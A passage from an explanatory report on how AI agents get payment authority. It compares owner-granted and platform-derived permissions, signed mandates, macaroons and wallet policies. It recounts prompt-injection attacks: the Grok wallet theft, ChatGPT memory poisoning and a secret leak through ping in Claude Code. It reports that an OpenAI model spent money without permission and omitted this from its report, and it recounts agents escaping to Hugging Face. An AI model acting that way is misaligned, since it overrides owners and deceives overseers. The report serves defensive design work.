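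The tokens had little real value, so the financial harm was small. OpenAI's main concern was that the model had relied on its own estimate of the likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. A model that reasons this way might also misjudge the harm when the money is real.

The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. An owner who relies on an agent's own account of its work may therefore miss the actions that matter most. OpenAI has since added protections to keep models offline during similar tests and expanded its monitoring of their activity.

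### Who bears the loss

The person who loses money because of a mistake is often not the one who could have prevented it. Bankr set the rules for its wallets, but after the theft from Grok's wallet, recovering the money depended on the attacker. Bankr did promise to reimburse customers after the later breach. Nobody can normally reverse a completed transfer on a blockchain, so a victim has to rely on the thief, the platform or a court.

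Bank customers have more protection, but giving an agent access may weaken it. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. The limit generally does not cover transfers by a person the consumer gave a means of access, such as a card or password, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. Because the rule refers to a person, it is open to dispute whether this exception applies when the customer gave the password to an AI agent.

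Derived entitlements make that argument harder to settle. Suppose a customer lets an agent view balances, and the bank's rule later lets the agent make payments because the agent's reputation score has risen. The customer supplied the password but never agreed to payments, and only the bank could have changed the rule. A contract that makes customers responsible for everything an outside agent does with their login would make the customer bear any loss from those payments, unless the law overrides the contract.

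## Designs that keep the power to widen authority with the owner

A platform can stop outsiders from widening an agent's authority by changing how it combines the owner's grants with the entitlements it derives from records. Under the rule G ∪ D(s), an action goes through if it appears in either set. A safer rule allows only actions that appear in both:

G ∩ D(s).

A record can then enable only actions the owner has already permitted, because every action in G ∩ D(s) is also in G, whatever the account state s. The owner can find the most an agent could ever do by reading the list of grants alone.

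In the earlier wallet platform example, D(s) was empty for non-members, so a strict intersection would stop them from looking up a balance. Under the new rule, D(s) must therefore list everything the platform offers an account in that state, including what it offers everybody. Suppose non-members can read and swap, members can also transfer, and the owner grants read and swap.

| Membership flag | Owner grants, G | Platform offers, D(s) | Allowed under the union | Allowed under the intersection |
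|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | read, swap | read, swap | read, swap | read, swap |
| 1 | read, swap | read, swap, transfer | read, swap, transfer | read, swap |

Under the intersection, a stranger who sends the membership token changes nothing.

### The Bankr case under both rules

In the common account of the theft from Grok's wallet, a gifted membership NFT enabled transfers. Suppose nobody at xAI had granted Grok's account the right to make them. Under the union, the NFT gives the account that right, and Bankr carries out the payment instruction in Grok's reply. Under the intersection, Bankr refuses because transfer is in D(s) but not in G. It would also refuse if it offered transfers to every account, with or without the NFT, because the owner still would not have granted the right.

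This works only if G is empty until the owner adds something. If Bankr had treated creating a wallet as consent to every function, G would have contained transfer and the theft would have succeeded under either rule. The owner must also add grants through a channel the agent can't use. If a post on X could add a grant, the attacker could have got Grok to post one before the payment instruction.

The intersection gives little protection to an owner who grants too much. Suppose the owner ticks every box during set-up, including transfers, while the wallet is not a member. The agent can't make transfers, and after a few months the owner may assume it never will. A stranger can then enable transfers by sending the wallet the token. The same applies to amounts: if the owner's limit is $5,000 and the platform's limit for non-members is $100, the agent is held to $100 only until somebody upgrades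 the wallet.

The intersection also does not help if the owner's grant itself depends on a record, such as a seller's score. Outsiders who can remove entries from D(s), for instance by posting bad ratings, can still block actions the owner wanted.

Some products combine intersection and union. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* describes a list of rules, written by the developer, that accept or reject transactions. The first rule that matches decides, and the system rejects anything that matches no rule. In one of Coinbase's examples, the first rule accepts any payment of up to 1 ether, and the second accepts up to 2 ether if the recipient is on an approved list. A payment must meet every condition within a rule, which is an intersection, but it needs to satisfy only one of the two rules, which is a union. Adding the second rule therefore doesn't restrict payments to approved recipients, because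 the first still lets the agent send up to 1 ether at a time to anyone.

### Accepting a token before it counts

A platform can also ignore a new token or membership until the owner accepts it. The wallet still can't block the token, but the platform calculates D(s) only from accepted tokens. A token sent by a stranger then has no effect, even if the token's standard doesn't require consent. As with signed consent to a token, the acceptance step has to be outside the agent's control.

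The platform may later attach new functions to a membership the owner has accepted. To prevent this from widening the agent's authority, the platform must record which functions the owner accepted and ask again before adding others. Requiring the owner's acceptance is also unsuitable for reputation scores, because owners who could choose which ratings counted would leave out the bad ones.

Bankr's *Safety & Access Control*, a guide for developers, has no such step for tokens that a wallet receives. It does describe something close to an intersection, in which club membership raises the daily message limit but a read-only key still blocks swaps and transfers. By that description, a gift of membership would let an agent with a read-only key ask more questions but not spend anything. A key is read-only only if the owner makes it so.

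### Grants that the owner signs

Owners often state a task's limits in ordinary language, and the agent passes them on to other agents that way. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that every agent along the way can silently change or misinterpret the limits. A signed grant puts them in a form that software can check. For example, the owner might sign a statement that the agent with a certain key may pay up to $200 in total to either of two shops before 6 p.m. The shop's software checks the signature, the agent's key and each condition. If another agent changes $200 to $2,000, the signature no longer matches.

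The agent can still make a bad purchase within these limits, and somebody has to track the total spent. If each shop sees only its own sales, both may accept $200. A stolen grant stops working when it expires, but an owner who wants to cancel it earlier needs a way to tell the shops.

### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

An agent may need to give another agent part of its authority without going back to the owner. Macaroons, a type of digital credential, let the holder add restrictions but not remove them. They use a keyed checksum, HMAC, which nobody can calculate without the key. Suppose a wallet service has a secret key K, and an agent wants a helper to pay a print shop:

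1. The service writes "wallet 7 may transfer" and calculates t₀ = HMAC(K, "wallet 7 may transfer"). It gives the agent the text and t₀.
2. The agent adds "at most $50 per payment" and calculates t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most $50 per payment").
3. It adds "only to the print shop" and calculates t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "only to the print shop"). The helper gets all three lines of text and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁.
4. When the helper requests a payment, the service recalculates the checksums from K, compares the last one with t₂ and checks both restrictions.

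A payment of $40 to the print shop goes through, but $60 to the print shop or $40 to anyone else fails. To remove the last restriction, the helper would need t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. It could add "at most $500 per payment", but the service would check both limits, so the $50 limit would still apply. If C₁ and C₂ are the sets of actions that the two restrictions allow, the helper can take only the actions in G ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂. It can still pay $40 many times unless the service counts the total, and anyone who steals the credential can do the same.

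Biscuits, a newer format, work similarly but use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without knowing the issuer's secret. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that no major identity provider supports either format natively, but that developers can apply the same principles to existing login systems. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells login systems.

Narrower credentials would not stop every attack Kolhe uses to argue for them. In one demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, and the reply contained a hidden instruction to buy shares. The assistant placed the order using its own authority, so restricting the research agent's credential would not have prevented the purchase. Kolhe also recommends human approval through a channel the agents can't access, which could have stopped it.

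Nor do these credentials limit any extra rights that the wallet service gives the helper for holding a membership token.

### Caps and allowlists outside the model

Spending caps limit the loss when an agent obeys a hostile instruction, and recipient allowlists limit who can receive the money. Both are much more reliable if ordinary code enforces them, because an attacker's text may override a limit written in the agent's prompt.

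AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a budget for each session. The service rejects any payment that would exceed the budget, and restores the deducted amount if a payment then can't be signed. Prompt injection can't raise the cap because the model has no part in the check. An attacker can still take whatever remains in the budget, and an allowlist won't help if the attacker controls one of the approved recipients.

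Someone who has the wallet's private key may be able to bypass these checks by signing a transaction elsewhere. Base advises developers not to let an agent generate its own key, because the key would appear in the conversation and perhaps in its logs. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, says more generally that checks are incomplete if an agent keeps any credentials that work outside the checked route.

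A policy may also check the wrong detail. Circle, the company behind USDC, lets owners of its agent wallets list the contracts an agent may call. If the USDC contract is on the list, the agent can use it to approve anyone to take USDC from the wallet later, because the list restricts which contracts the agent can call, not whom it can approve. The owner needs a separate rule on recipients to prevent this. Even then, anyone already approved can take the USDC without going through Circle's checks.

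### Approving one version of an entry

When an agent's owner approves a registry entry or a tool, the platform can pin it by storing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The agent then compares the stored hash with the current one before each use. If whoever controls the entry changes the endpoint, or the publisher of a read-only calendar tool adds a function that deletes appointments, the hashes no longer match and the agent has to stop until its owner approves the new version.

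Pinning the software itself would have protected existing users of the email package postmark-mcp, because their agents would have kept using an earlier, harmless version. But a hash of the registry entry does not cover a program running on someone else's server, so the operator can change that program without changing the entry. Pinned software also misses security fixes until the owner approves them, and pinning does not protect an owner who approves every update without checking it.

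### Approvals, notices and waiting periods

Before a change takes effect, the platform can compare what the agent may do now with what it could do afterwards. If the change would allow any new action, the platform can require fresh approval from the owner and send a notice. Changes that only remove permissions need no approval. Comparing actions is better than checking for changed records, because a change to the platform's own rules can widen authority while every record stays the same.

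Circle emails a single-use code that the owner must enter to confirm each policy change. This offers little protection if the agent can read that mailbox, which is quite possible if it handles its owner's email. An allowlist also stops applying while the owner changes it, because they must first reset the rules for that blockchain and then put back the ones they want.

A waiting period helps if an attacker steals the owner's login or tricks the owner into approving something. The platform announces the new permission but doesn't activate it until the period ends, and the owner can cancel it before then. If the owner reads notices once a day and the attacker acts at a random time, a six-hour delay gives the owner a one-in-four chance of seeing the change in time, and a 24-hour delay ensures it. Changes to the delay must also wait, because otherwise the attacker could first set it to zero.

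### Session permissions and wallet policies

Several companies now sell or publish systems that use some of these designs. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* describes session permissions, which let an app or agent spend from a user's wallet within fixed limits. The app asks for permission to spend, for example, 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether. MetaMask shows the user the amount and dates, and the user can change them if the request allows it. The permission goes to a separate session account, which holds no tokens of its own. In this example, the app could take at most 300 USDC over 30 days.

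According to Eco, code on the blockchain checks each payment against the cap, the permitted recipients and the time window, and cancels it if any check fails. The user can revoke the permission from the wallet without the app's cooperation. MetaMask's browser extension does not let apps request an older and more general type of delegation, because a delegation without limits could expose the whole wallet.

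Other companies keep the wallet's keys and check a policy before signing. Privy, the wallet company whose service Bankr used, distinguishes between owners and signers. A signer can make payments within a policy, but only an owner can change the policy or add signers. This protects the policy only if the agent is a signer. Privy also supports wallets that belong to the agent. If the agent's key has the owner's rights, an injected instruction could get the agent to change its own limits. An owner can also export the private key and then sign transactions without Privy.

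Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* promises that its policies still apply if an attacker steals a developer's credentials. But Coinbase lets developers give an API key permission to modify policies, and a thief with that key could presumably remove the limits first. The agent should have a key without this permission.

TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes wallets on the TON blockchain that store the owner's address and a separate key for the agent. The owner can replace or remove the agent's key without moving the money. TON calls the contracts an unaudited preview and recommends depositing only what the owner is willing to risk.

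| System | Who can change the limits | Can a change in account state get around them? |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMask session permissions | The user | No, but the app can spend anything that others send to the session account |
| Privy | The owners of the wallet and the policy | No, a signer's policy still applies |
| Coinbase | Anyone with a key or login that can modify policies | Not under rules that check only the recipient, amount or network |
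| Circle | Someone who can set a policy and read the emailed code | An earlier approval to take tokens still works outside the checks |
| TON | The owner | If the balance is the only limit, a deposit raises it |
| AWS | The developer | No, a deposit does not raise the session's budget |

Card companies are building similar controls. In June 2026, Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines, which lets a business set what its agents may buy and how much they may spend. Mastercard enforces those limits when the agent pays, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. An agent bought digital services this way during a pilot in Singapore.

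### Signed mandates in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now continuing the work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces a general permission to spend with signed mandates for particular purchases. If the user won't be present for the purchase, it works as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates, one describing what it may buy and the other how it may pay.
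2. A "trusted surface", which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the mandates to the user and gets their consent. The signed mandates name the agent's key.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase, and the merchant signs the final order.
4. The agent uses its key to sign closed mandates containing the hash of that order.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures, the hash and the user's conditions before the sale goes through.

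The sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* let an agent buy one type of trainer from one merchant for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds a pair for $199. If someone changes the order afterwards, its hash no longer matches. Other conditions can set a total budget, the permitted dates or how often the agent may buy.

Only the user can widen an open mandate, by approving a new one. A token in the user's wallet or a rise in a seller's score doesn't widen it, because every condition must still hold. AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires software to reject any condition it doesn't recognise, so an old program can't ignore a new kind of limit and allow the purchase.

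The agent drafts the mandate, however, so a compromised agent could ask for more than the task needs, and the user might not notice. It could also try to use one mandate for several orders. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, but a compromised agent may ignore the rule, so somebody on the payment side has to detect the second use. Mandates also protect only payments that go through AP2, not money that an agent can send directly from a wallet.

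AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50, apparently meaning dollars. If one program writes dollars and another reads cents, the limit will be wrong by a factor of 100.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Most of these designs assume that the model may do whatever an attacker wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and two security groups, argues that agent systems in general should make this assumption, just as an operating system doesn't rely on programs to behave well. Under this approach, an authorised person sets the policy, and a "reference monitor" outside the model checks every action against it before the action takes effect. Web pages, documents and other outside material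 can't expand the agent's permissions.

The researchers examined eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. In one, an attacker used a malicious web page or document to plant instructions in ChatGPT's stored memories. The app treated these as the user's own preferences and sent later conversations to the attacker. An outsider had changed a record the system relied on, much as a stranger can by sending a membership token.

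Another attack exploited an allowlist. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Hidden instructions in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and include them in an address it looked up with `ping`. As with Circle's contract list, the policy allowed the command regardless of what the agent did with it.

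All eleven attacks involved a failure to control where information went. Permission to read a file and permission to send a message may each be reasonable, but together they allow a leak. To prevent this, the system can label private data and block messages that contain it. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so to be safe the system must assume that the model's output carries every label from its input. The labels soon spread to almost everything, and the agent can't send anything.

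The paper predicts that its proposals would eliminate "a large fraction" of attacks, provided that the remaining problems are solved, but it does not measure how many they would prevent. The prediction is an expert judgement based on attacks that the researchers chose and analysed after the event. It supports putting limits outside the model, but it cannot be used to estimate how much an owner's risk would fall.

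One unsolved problem is how to write the policy. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task may change with each request. A rule such as "don't share sensitive data" is also hard to turn into code. A second model could write or enforce the policy, but an attacker might manipulate that model too.

Critics also doubt that any such system can contain a very capable agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and reach the internet. The paper argues that the service should have been inside the security boundary, so the incident shows poor implementation and not a flaw in the approach. That diagnosis is fair, but being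 sure in advance that no check is missing is harder than identifying a missing one after an escape.

### What these designs cost

The more often an owner has to approve something, the less attention each request is likely to get. In one of the eleven attacks, a malicious support ticket caused the code editor Cursor to leak secrets, but only if the developer had turned off the relevant confirmations. Approving each payment also makes little sense for the smallest purchases, because ten seconds of an employee's time at $20 an hour costs more than five times the median x402 payment. Owners can instead approve a budget and save individual approvals for large payments or new permissions.

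Setting up an agent also takes longer. MetaMask users must upgrade to a smart account before they can grant session permissions, and Circle recommends a separate contract allowlist for every blockchain the agent uses. If an owner starts with no grants and adds them as needed, the agent will sometimes stop halfway through a job.

Allowlists make markets less open. If an agent may pay only approved sellers, a new seller can't win its business by offering a lower price. One compromise is to allow small payments to unknown sellers but cap the total at risk, as AgentValve does across a whole network. Merchants may restrict agents too. One of AP2's two ways of signing mandates relies on the company that provides the agent, so merchants and payment companies must decide which providers to trust, and a small provider may struggle to get accepted.

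Some payment networks may also bring back ratings. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* describes a scheme that certifies an agent's authorised capabilities through an "Agent Trust Rating". The rating would be another derived entitlement if a higher score added capabilities the owner never granted.

A design that lets only the owner widen authority makes the owner's key or login more valuable to an attacker. The risk is greater when one company signs for many people. AP2 requires agent providers to keep their signing keys where the agent can't use them, because someone with such a key could create mandates that the provider's customers had never seen. Privy lets a group of keys own a wallet. The owner can require several of them for any change, so a thief with one key can't change the policy. But an owner who loses too many keys can't change it either, even to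 remove the agent.
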